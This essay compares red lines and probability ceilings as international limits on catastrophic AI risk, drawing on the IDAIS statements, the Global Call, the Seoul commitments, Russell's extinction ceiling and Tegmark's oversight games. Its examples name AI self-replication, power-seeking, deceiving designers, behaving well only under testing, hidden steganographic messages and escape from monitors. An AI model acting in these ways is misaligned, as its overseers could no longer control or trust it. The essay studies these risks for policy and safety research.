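# Red lines and probability ceilings as international limits on catastrophic AI risk

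## Two ways to write an international limit on AI risk

Red lines and probability ceilings are two forms that an international limit on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) could take. With a red line, states forbid a particular use, behaviour or capability of AI, regardless of how likely it is to cause harm. With a probability ceiling, states define a catastrophe and a period of time, and agree that the probability of that catastrophe in that period must not exceed, say, one in a million. Proponents of both forms worry that people could misuse very capable AI systems or lose control of them, and that this could contribute to disasters no single country could contain. Some proposals define a catastrophe by the number of deaths, others by financial losses, and others only as human extinction. As of late 2026, no treaty appears to set a limit of either form.

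### One worry, two rules

One risk is that an AI system helps someone build a biological weapon that starts a pandemic. A red line against this might read, "No one may release an AI system that can substantially help a person make a pandemic pathogen." A ceiling might read, "The probability that AI helps cause a pandemic that kills more than a million people must stay below 1 in 10,000 in any year." The wordings and figures are only illustrations.

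An inspector who applies the first rule has to find out what the system can do. She could give it to people with some training in biology and see whether they get much further with it than with a textbook and a search engine. If they do, the system is over the line, even if the developer vets its customers and almost none of them wish anyone harm.

The second rule requires estimating how many people would want such a weapon, how many of them could get access to the system, how much it would help them, and whether the pathogen would spread. A very capable system could satisfy this rule if its safeguards were good enough. But many weaker systems, none of which crosses the red line, could together push the yearly probability over the ceiling, because the ceiling applies to the total.

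A probability ceiling also lets anyone calculate the total risk it allows over time. If the chance of the pandemic is exactly 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance over a century is about 1 percent (1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.00995). A red line doesn't put a figure on the risk that remains even if everybody obeys it. A determined group might still cause the pandemic without much help from AI, or by using several weak systems.

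The two forms have different precedents. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal launched in September 2025, cite arms control treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents. Numerical limits are established in safety regulation. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear power, shipping, aviation and space as industries where limits on the probability and severity of harm are common.

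### Where the red-line form came from

Most current discussion of AI red lines goes back to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. According to the organisers' own history, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. That meeting produced a general call for coordinated research and governance. At the second, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the participants agreed on the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

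The Beijing signatories proposed five prohibitions and called the list non-exhaustive. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about whether it might do any of these things. The prohibition on deception protects the other four, because inspecting for violations of them is nearly worthless if a system can hide what it is capable of.

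The signatories also sketched how to enforce the lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain sizes or levels of ability, adopt aligned national rules, and open global markets only to countries whose rules had passed an international audit. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a line, and the signatories listed "quantitative guarantees" among the acceptable kinds of proof. Numbers were therefore included from the beginning as evidence that a developer is keeping to a prohibition, but the prohibition itself was not defined by a number.

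On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this did not commit them to anything.

The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with enforcement. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* printed the recommendations in full. The participants wanted regulators to set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability somewhat short of a red line. Models below such a threshold would need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. The safety case would have to show that the design achieves "a low probability of harm", but the participants did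 not say how low. A regulator needs some idea of the answer to accept or reject a safety case, and writing it down would give her something much like a probability ceiling.

The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on deception by AI systems. Its participants called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. *Special Edition* (2025), a report by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, found much of the content familiar from earlier statements. Earlier signatories had described the risks as largely in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. The fifth dialogue, held in London in 2026, concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua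 experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists practical priorities: protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening safeguards on the most advanced models, and building the capacity to evaluate them.

All of these are statements by scientists and policy experts. The *Global Call* was meant to move the idea from scientists to governments. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it, and one organiser came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. They launched it during the 80th session of the United Nations General Assembly. By July 2026, more than 300 prominent people and more than 90 organisations supported it. Fifteen of the individual signatories are Nobel or Turing laureates, and eleven are former heads of state or ministers. Senior staff at AI companies also signed, including OpenAI's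 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

The signatories urge governments to reach an agreement on red lines, in working order and with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers' own list of next steps is more modest. What they envisage by that date is a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement that launches them. A treaty would come later and would rest on three pillars:

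- a clear list of prohibitions
- verification mechanisms that outsiders can audit
- an independent body, which the parties would set up, to oversee implementation

There is no list of prohibitions yet. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives examples, from nuclear command to self-replicating systems, but endorses none of them and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This makes the appeal easy to sign, but it also means that the 300 signatures show support for having red lines and little about which ones. The organisers partly address this by reporting that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each of six workshops they convened after the launch: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. However, people who attend a workshop on red lines are not a random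 sample, and their agreement on an area of risk does not amount to agreement on the wording of a prohibition.

### The Seoul commitments

Between the Beijing and Venice meetings, sixteen AI companies made a different kind of promise. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the voluntary pledges in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would continue with a model only if it judged that the risk left after all safeguards stayed below those thresholds. If no safeguards could achieve this, it would not develop or deploy the model.

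The words "unless adequately mitigated" put this promise between a red line and a probability ceiling. A red line would rule out a model that can help a person make a pandemic pathogen, whatever its safeguards. Under the Seoul wording, the decision depends on those safeguards, including whether the model refuses such requests, whether users can trick it into answering, and whether a thief could copy it. "Adequately" is most naturally read as meaning that the remaining chance of disaster is low enough, which is how a probability ceiling works, except that nobody has specified the probability.

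The Seoul text lets companies define their thresholds through model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. The best-known company frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rely mainly on capabilities. Governments may have a say "as appropriate", but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its own safeguards suffice, so the Seoul text is a poor model for a limit between states that distrust each other.

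The next day, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to work together to define the thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

### Probability ceilings have no campaign

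Probability ceilings have no equivalent of the Dialogues or the *Global Call*. Individual researchers, including Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, have proposed numbers, but no group of heads of state has endorsed one. Schuett and colleagues describe the literature on risk thresholds as nascent for AI and extensive for other industries. At least some of the people who want a number also want prohibitions. Russell helped to found the Dialogues, and both he and Tegmark signed the *Global Call*.

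### What the terms mean

The two forms are hard to compare partly because people use the same words for different things. The definitions that Schuett and colleagues wrote for a survey of AI experts are a reasonable place to start.

**Risk** is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A **threshold** is a point, fixed in advance, above which additional safeguards become necessary. A **risk threshold** sets that point as a level of probability and severity. A **probability ceiling** is stricter, because the parties may not exceed it, whereas exceeding an ordinary threshold might only prompt a closer look. The definition of the catastrophe fixes the severity, and the ceiling sets the maximum probability.

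A **capability threshold** is a level of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. In the pandemic case, if a company's model can guide a novice through the hard steps of making a pathogen, the threshold might require the company to screen its users and secure the model before release. A **red line**, in the survey's sense, marks capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of safeguards.

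That last definition covers only what AI systems can do. The *Global Call* organisers and the World Economic Forum (2025) also apply the term to what people do with AI. A *use red line* forbids people from using AI in certain ways, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A *behaviour red line* forbids AI systems that act, or can act, in certain ways, such as copying themselves without permission. All five Beijing red lines are behaviour red lines.

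The larger disagreement is about whether red lines depend on safeguards, and Schuett and colleagues warn that the term has no universally accepted definition. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and described red lines as the points where AI development would become unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* also describes the 27 nations as setting "red lines", although the ministers had agreed to define thresholds that depend on safeguards. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* uses the term both ways. Its organisers define red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", but a few paragraphs later they cite the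 companies' safety frameworks, which let development continue once the right safeguards are in place, as red lines already in operation.

The strict sense of "red line", a limit that may not be crossed however good the safeguards are, is more useful. If good enough safeguards make crossing it acceptable, a red line is just a capability threshold, and there is little left to compare with a probability ceiling.

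The surveyed experts treated red lines and risk thresholds differently when asked what should happen if one is crossed. In September and October 2024, 166 of the 379 people invited rated statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They supported having red lines (a mean of 1.01) about as much as having risk thresholds (1.07). They also agreed that a company whose system crosses a red line should pause development and deployment (1.27). But the mean was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block deployment, mainly because respondents did not trust current methods of estimating risk. The survey had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea at all, so the general support is weak evidence. The gap between 1.27 and 0.00 is more informative. It shows that these experts were willing to let a red line determine whether a company pauses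 but wanted risk thresholds only to inform decisions.

### What a government would need to know

A government choosing between red lines and probability ceilings, or combining them, must first decide whether a red line is a different kind of rule or a ceiling with an unstated number. It must then find partners. A ban on pandemic weapons is easy to defend in public, but a minister who signs a ceiling endorses some chance of mass death as acceptable, and rival states may not agree on what that chance should be. Any agreement also needs inspectors, who can test a model's behavior to some extent but cannot directly observe a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year.

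Companies and states will look for ways around either kind of limit, such as training a model to stop just short of a forbidden capability or hiring the forecaster with the lowest estimate. When a limit fails, someone has to decide, possibly within days, what happens to the system, its developer and the country that hosts it. A ceiling also has to be divided among countries, a problem that a flat prohibition seems to avoid. If the whole world may run a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the parties have to settle how much of that risk to allot to the United States, to China, and to a country that has not yet built anything dangerous but wants to.

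## How a red line is specified

The red line in the pandemic example is more specific than most real proposals. It covers releasing a system but not building one, applies to everyone, and has no exceptions. However, it doesn't specify how much help is "substantial" or who has to show that a system complies. Negotiators who all agree that AI must not help terrorists could still disagree about each of these points.

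### The parts of a prohibition

The table takes apart two of the Beijing red lines and four of the examples on the *Global Call* website.

| Subject | Proposal | What the line forbids | Stage | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | IDAIS | Systems able to copy or improve themselves | Not specified | Unless a human explicitly approves and assists |
| Power-seeking | IDAIS | Actions that increase a system's own power and influence | Not specified | Only if "unduly" |
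| Replication | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Systems capable of replicating or "significantly" improving themselves | Development and deployment | Unless a human explicitly authorises it |
| Cyberattack | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Release | Only if "uncontrolled" |
| Nuclear weapons | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Giving AI systems launch authority or critical command decisions | Use | None |
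| Shutdown | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Systems that people cannot immediately terminate after losing meaningful control of them | Development | None |

The Beijing lines all start with "No AI system" or "No AI systems". An AI system can't sign a treaty or pay a fine, so some person or institution has to answer for it. The IDAIS signatories made developers responsible, and the *Global Call* organisers expect governments to license systems and punish violations. The nuclear line binds governments directly, because only a government can hand over the authority to launch its weapons.

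The stage at which a red line applies matters because a ban on deployment alone lets a company build a forbidden system and keep it in-house. This is a serious gap for systems that can do AI research, which may be worth more to a company for its own research than as a product. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) asked AI researchers what companies would do with such systems. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release.

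Banning development closes this gap, but then someone has to judge what a system will be able to do before it is finished. The first IDAIS statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, therefore asked developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators during training as well as before deployment. IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), added that states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case before training continues.

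Some red lines have explicit exceptions. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) lists as a candidate a ban on AI systems that physically attack people, with a possible exception for authorised military systems that comply with the laws of war. Other exceptions are easy to overlook because they consist of a single adjective. The same list includes a ban on "unauthorized" surveillance, which would let a government that issues its own authorisations monitor its entire population and still comply.

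Finally, the treaty has to say who bears the burden of proof, because this decides whether unclear cases are legal. IDAIS puts the burden on developers, which makes unclear cases illegal, whereas they would be legal if an inspector had to prove that a system was over the line. The treaty also has to set how close to certain the proof must be.

### Words of degree and words of condition

Most of these lines are categorical, meaning that they forbid something however useful it might be. But their boundaries often depend on matters of degree. The Beijing wording prohibits an AI system from increasing its power only if it does so "unduly", and from helping weapon designers only if it helps "substantially". A system that can mislead its designers crosses a line only if it can do so "consistently", and one that carries out cyberattacks crosses one only if the losses are "serious". The signatories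 called for methods to make the lines measurable, but set no measures themselves.

Deleting these words wouldn't help much. The *Global Call* example on weapons omits "substantially" and forbids deploying AI systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, that includes a system that translates chemistry papers. No government is likely to ban that, so regulators would put "substantially" back in. What counts as effective advice on such weapons also varies with the user's intent and background knowledge, as the World Economic Forum contributors concede. A clear summary of a laboratory technique might help a novice a lot but be worthless to a virologist.

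Other boundaries depend on a condition, usually that a human has given permission. The Beijing signatories required "explicit human approval and assistance" before a system may copy or improve itself, and they counted the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities" as copying. The *Global Call* organisers' later version, which they present as the consensus of Chinese and American scientists, requires only authorisation. The words "and assistance" therefore determine whether a company may fully automate its AI research. If managers approve a project in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor with no human help, the system crosses the Beijing line, because it can do this without assistance, but it satisfies the later version.

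A human can also give permission without making a real decision. The *Global Call* example on autonomous weapons requires "meaningful human control" over killing. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed workshop in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines. Participants pointed out how hard it is to tell whether a human overseer is deciding anything or just approving whatever the machine recommends. Few people would say, for example, that an officer who approves every proposed target within two seconds has meaningful control.

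The boundary in the *Global Call* cyber example depends on third parties. The example covers AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". If defenders learn to patch faster, a system that was over the line could fall under it without changing.

The World Economic Forum contributors wanted a red line to have three properties: the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable, it is obviously unacceptable, and the line applies in the same way everywhere. They admitted that several of their candidates fall short. Defamation law, for instance, differs between countries. The first two properties are also in tension. Copying a model's files is easy to define, but companies do it routinely and without objection. Adding "without authorisation" limits the ban to objectionable copying but requires a definition of authorisation.

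### Narrowing the grey area

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy website, gives a method for drawing red lines. Policymakers, regulators and experts first describe one case that is definitely acceptable and one that is definitely unacceptable, with a grey area between them. They then study particular cases to narrow the grey area until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. Developers then have to prove that their systems stay on the acceptable side of the line.

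The article treats self-replication as one of the easier lines to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. For example, the method might be applied to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. In the acceptable case, an engineer tells the agent to back up its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on a company server. In the unacceptable case, the agent copies its weights to a rented server abroad during an unrelated task and starts running there, without being asked.

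Regulators would then have to rule on cases like these:

- An agent splits a large job among fifty new instances of itself. The operator has given it general permission to do so, but didn't approve this occasion. Regulators could accept general permission if it caps the number of instances and keeps them on the operator's own machines.
- An agent submits 200 software changes for approval, and one of them copies its weights to another server. A tired engineer approves the whole batch. Regulators could rule that approval only counts if the request clearly mentioned the copying.
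- A model produces training data for a smaller, weaker model. The Beijing wording allows this, because the new system doesn't have similar or greater abilities. Regulators would still need a test for when the smaller model has caught up.

People might dispute these rulings, but most depend on facts that leave evidence, such as which files moved, where they went and what the engineer had seen before she approved. The rulings are also somewhat urgent because the OECD.AI article lists self-replication among the unsafe behaviours that can result from how developers currently train language models.

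However, the article treats copying and improving as a single red line, and the method works much less well for improving. An engineer who uses an AI assistant to fix a bug in training code is presumably on the acceptable side, and a system that repeatedly redesigns itself with no human involved is on the other. The cases in between form a continuous range in which people contribute less and less, and companies are already somewhere along it. Participants at the London workshop expected any threshold to be contentious for this reason. They also discussed a narrower ban on systems that update their own weights in real time. That would be easier to define, but a system could get around it by training a successor overnight to replace it the next morning.

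Power-seeking is even harder to specify, because the same action can be harmless or alarming depending on its purpose. The OECD.AI article raises the questions of whether a persuasive answer counts and whether a system may gather more computing power to reach a user's harmless goal. It tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future".

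The definition correctly prohibits an agent from secretly moving company money into an account that only it can use. But it also prohibits an acceptable action, asking the operator for more memory to finish a calculation, if the operator grants enough of it. Installing a very useful piece of software is prohibited too. The definition allows an agent to try to steal the money and fail, because the attempt didn't increase its capabilities. It also allows an agent to gain a little influence in each of a thousand steps, since no single step is substantial.

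The article falls back on a list of special cases. The London participants discussed some candidates, including a ban on giving advanced models access to the hardware they run on, or to large financial and cloud computing services. An inspector could understand such a ban. But the participants noticed that a capable model might persuade a person to get the resources for it, which the list wouldn't cover.

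### Concrete lines can miss the danger

One of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, a forecaster at a nonprofit, thought this problem was inherent in any red line on self-improvement. The danger people have in mind is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster until humans are no longer needed. The forecaster argued that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from that danger.

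The rule "No AI system may improve itself autonomously" describes the danger fairly well, but nobody can say exactly when a system breaks it. The rule "No AI system may score above 80 percent on this test of research engineering" is much clearer, but the score may not reflect how dangerous a system is. One system might score 90 percent because it is good at short, tidy exercises and still be useless for real research. Another might score 70 percent and speed up its developer's work enormously, because humans can quickly do the work it fails at.

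The study is useful mainly for its arguments. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The team invited 182 people found through publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations, so the 25 who agreed aren't a representative sample. One author coded the transcripts alone, and an AI model sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts.

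The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments". This is weaker than a prohibition, since the response could be an emergency inspection. An interviewee who liked red lines in this sense might still oppose a ban.

Even so, the interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. The clearest divide by affiliation was over the danger itself. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research and discussed the prospect regularly at work, while academics more often expected major obstacles, and some had hardly considered the question. But skepticism about the danger seems to explain at most part of the doubt about red lines. The study identifies seven interviewees in its discussion of red lines, and most of them had reservations, though none is an academic. Two worked at leading companies,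 three used to, and two worked at nonprofits. The two current employees have an obvious interest in avoiding hard limits on their work, but this is less true of the other five.

Some of the reservations were about timing. A researcher at a leading company thought that AI might automate AI research and that this might be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have blocked progress for nothing. A former company researcher worried that a line drawn too early could handicap useful work and that one drawn too late would be useless. Almost all the interviewees favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research, and five clearly preferred this to fixed thresholds. Reporting avoids the timing problem because nobody has to decide in advance what level of automation is dangerous, but it leaves open what a government should do when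 it receives an alarming report.

The best argument for crude lines came from another former company researcher, who called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will stop some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones, but everybody can read it, and no official can quietly bend it for a favoured company. This argument is stronger for international limits than for domestic ones. A country with competent regulators might reasonably rely on their judgement at home, but rival states are unlikely to let each other's experts decide, case by case, which systems are too dangerous. For them, a somewhat inaccurate rule that both can apply may be the best available option. The argument only holds if the rule tracks the danger at least roughly, and a rule based on a test score from a few years ago may not.

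The dilemma is also much milder for some red lines than for others. When a government lets an AI system launch nuclear weapons, the forbidden act is itself the danger, so describing it precisely loses little. With self-improvement, people fear what the process might lead to, and a concrete line can only describe an early sign of that outcome.

### Capability, propensity and use

The drafter of a behaviour red line also has to decide whether it applies to what AI systems can do or to what they tend to do. For surveillance, a *capability line* might forbid building a system that can follow a person through a city's cameras. A *propensity line* would allow a system with this ability as long as it reliably refuses to use it, even when its owner asks it to track someone. A use red line would only forbid the police to run such a system on public streets.

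The Beijing statement mixes the first two. Its lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid systems that are "able to" do these things, while its line on power-seeking forbids only the actions. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, instead described a ban on developing systems that can seek power. That would ban a system that could seize power but never tries to, which the statement itself would allow.

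A capability line doesn't rely on anyone's good intentions, including the system's. If no system can design a pathogen, someone who steals a system can't use it to design one. The drawback is that the banned ability often has legitimate uses. The London participants discussed banning the deployment of any model capable of steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking text. An ordinary chatbot can write a poem in which the first letters of the lines spell a word, so a literal version of this rule would ban ordinary chatbots. Capability lines also miss the harm that less capable systems can do when someone gives them too much authority, such as control of a missile silo.

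Propensity lines let developers keep useful abilities, but a tendency is easier to change or hide than an ability. A user might find a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, or a thief might retrain the model. The London participants also worried about models that behave well only when they detect a test.

Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, proposes propensity lines with exact numbers. Lee argues that nobody can list every harmful output in advance, so regulators should look at the priorities that produce them. The method gives a model thousands of forced choices between ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power, and records how often it chooses each one. A model crosses one red line if it ranks power among its top five values, and another if it chooses security at least 95 percent of the time when security is an option. All seven models Lee tested ranked power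 ninth or tenth, but one, GPT-5 nano, crossed the second line by choosing security 96.6 percent of the time.

Anybody can repeat this measurement, which makes the lines unusually clear. But Lee derived the cut-offs from the same seven models, so crossing one shows that a model is unusual, not that it is dangerous. Lee also acknowledges that the link between these rankings and a model's behavior in free conversation still needs validation. A model that always picks "security" in a questionnaire might be harmless, and one with admirable answers might still help with a cyberattack.

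Use lines don't restrict an AI system's abilities or tendencies, so they interfere least with beneficial work. They also fit familiar law, which mostly punishes people after they do something wrong. But they miss harm that no person intended, such as when an agent breaks into a computer system because that was the quickest way to finish its task. Punishment also does little about the worst cases. The OECD.AI article argues that fines and prison sentences can't deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control, and there might be nobody left to impose them.

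Combining the types doesn't always close the gaps. The *Global Call* example on persuasion forbids deploying systems that demonstrably persuade better than human experts *and* that people use to manipulate large populations at once. A system slightly less persuasive than an expert could manipulate a hundred million voters without crossing the line, because it doesn't meet the first condition. Replacing "and" with "or" would ban that system, but it would also ban one that persuades better than experts and is used only to help people quit smoking.

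## How a probability ceiling is specified

A probability ceiling doesn't describe forbidden acts, so its drafters can do without words like "unduly" and "substantially". It has the general form:

P(harm of at least severity *S*, caused by AI, within period *T*) ≤ *p*

Negotiators would probably argue most about *p*, the maximum probability, but the other choices can make a ceiling thousands of times stricter or looser. Two American aviation limits illustrate this. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites a maximum fatality rate of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives a limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour, a figure from Koessler and colleagues. The two limits are compatible because the second applies only to failures that would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely.

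### Severity

People who estimate the probability of AI "doom" often mean different things by it. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, some mean human extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

More formal definitions of catastrophe also vary. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets the threshold at more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. The paper contrasts this with a forecasting tournament that required 800 million deaths.

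Definitions that combine deaths and money also imply an exchange rate between them. California's two figures imply $20 million per death, and those of Saeri and colleagues imply $100,000. The survey's financial threshold is therefore very low relative to its threshold for deaths. Large stock markets can lose more than $100 billion on a bad day, so a treaty with this definition would have to specify whether falling share prices count.

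A single ceiling also treats every harm above *S* alike, whether it kills a million people or everybody. Setting several ceilings could fix this. Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". They might, for instance, allow a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 for a $100 billion loss, 1 in 100,000 for a million deaths, and far less for extinction.

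### Causation and added risk

Suppose that the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic was 3 in 10,000 before capable AI existed and is 5 in 10,000 now, and that AI plays some part in four-fifths of the current risk. The chance of a pandemic that involves AI is then 4 in 10,000, but AI has added only 2 in 10,000, because some of the people who now use it would have succeeded without it. The world would therefore exceed a ceiling of 3 in 10,000 if the ceiling covered every pandemic that involves AI, but not if it covered only the risk that AI has added.

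Added risk seems like the better measure, since it is the only part of the total risk that restricting AI could remove. However, measuring it requires estimating what would happen without AI, which Jackson and colleagues expect to become harder. As attackers use AI for more of their routine work, fewer attacks will show what people can do unaided. Even now, public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a role.

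The parties would also have to decide whether to count AI's benefits. If a ceiling applied to the net change in risk, a country could offset the risk from a model that helps people make pathogens with one that helps design vaccines. The formula above rules this out, because it counts only the harm that AI causes.

### Period and scope

Some dangers are present every year, such as an asteroid strike, and others come with a single event, such as the creation of a new kind of AI system. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) therefore gives separate estimates for ten years, fifty years and single events. The period a ceiling covers can determine whether a single event is allowed. Suppose a company wants to launch a system with a slightly less than 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and nothing else is dangerous. A ceiling of 1 percent per century would allow the launch. A ceiling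 of 1 in 10,000 per year permits almost the same total risk over a century, but it would forbid the launch because the risk would be nearly 100 times that year's limit.

A yearly ceiling also accounts poorly for delayed harm. If a company publishes a model's weights in December, most of the danger falls in later years, when nobody can take the weights back. The parties could instead limit the probability that systems released in a given year *ever* cause a catastrophe, though this requires forecasting much further ahead.

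The limit can apply to each AI system or to the combined risk from all systems worldwide. Nuclear regulators mostly set limits per reactor. The US goal that Engels and colleagues cite is a yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor, so 400 reactors exactly at that limit would together average one core damage accident about every 25 years. A limit per system makes it clear who has to comply, but the total risk grows with the number of systems. With 1,000 AI systems at a yearly risk of 1 in a million each, the world's yearly risk could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The drafters would also have to decide whether a modified copy of a model counts as a new system with its own limit. A worldwide ceiling avoids both problems, but the parties must then divide it among themselves.

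### Russell's ceiling for extinction

The best-known value for *p* comes from Russell, who derives it from nuclear power. He reasons that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion (quoted in Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*). Russell doesn't give a period for the extinction figures in that quote, but Shortform's summary of a December 2025 podcast has "less than 1 in 100 million annually", so he presumably means a yearly limit.

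Most people would agree that the limit should be lower for extinction than for a meltdown, because extinction is worse, but it is much less clear how much lower. Russell divides the meltdown limit by 10 to 100, which is very lenient compared with scaling it in proportion to the number of deaths. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, proportional scaling would mean dividing by about 8 million, which gives a ceiling near 1 in 80 trillion a year.

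Russell's starting point is also debatable. The US goal for core damage is a thousand times looser than his figure for a meltdown. Core damage doesn't always release much radiation, so the two numbers may describe different events. But if he had started from the American goal, the same division would have given an extinction ceiling of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year.

Over a century, constant yearly probabilities this small grow about a hundredfold:

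| Limit | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| US goal for core damage at one reactor | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Russell's figure for a meltdown | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Russell's looser ceiling for extinction | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1 million |
| Russell's stricter ceiling for extinction | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10 million |

Russell concluded that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". This is hard to reconcile with the estimates in the same article, where the heads of AI companies put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Dividing 10 percent by the limit of one in 100 million gives ten million. The numbers match if one spreads the 10 percent evenly over a century, at about 1 in 1,000 per year, but Russell didn't say whether he did this. Spreading it over ten years instead would give about 1 in 100 per year,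 which is ten times further over the limit.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

Russell's proposal concerns the number on the right-hand side of the formula, while Max Tegmark has focused on the probability on the left. He wants AI companies, before they release a highly advanced system, to calculate its "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered before the first nuclear test in 1945 whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark's calculations gave a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

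The relevant calculations are in the paper by Engels and colleagues, which Tegmark co-wrote. It examines how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. The team had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them.
- In Debate, a judge hears two models argue opposite sides of a question and tries to pick the correct one.
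- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a flaw that another model may have hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI system from escaping from a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens.

The team used the results to calculate each model's Elo rating in each role, a measure of relative strength used in chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini therefore wins about one game in eleven.

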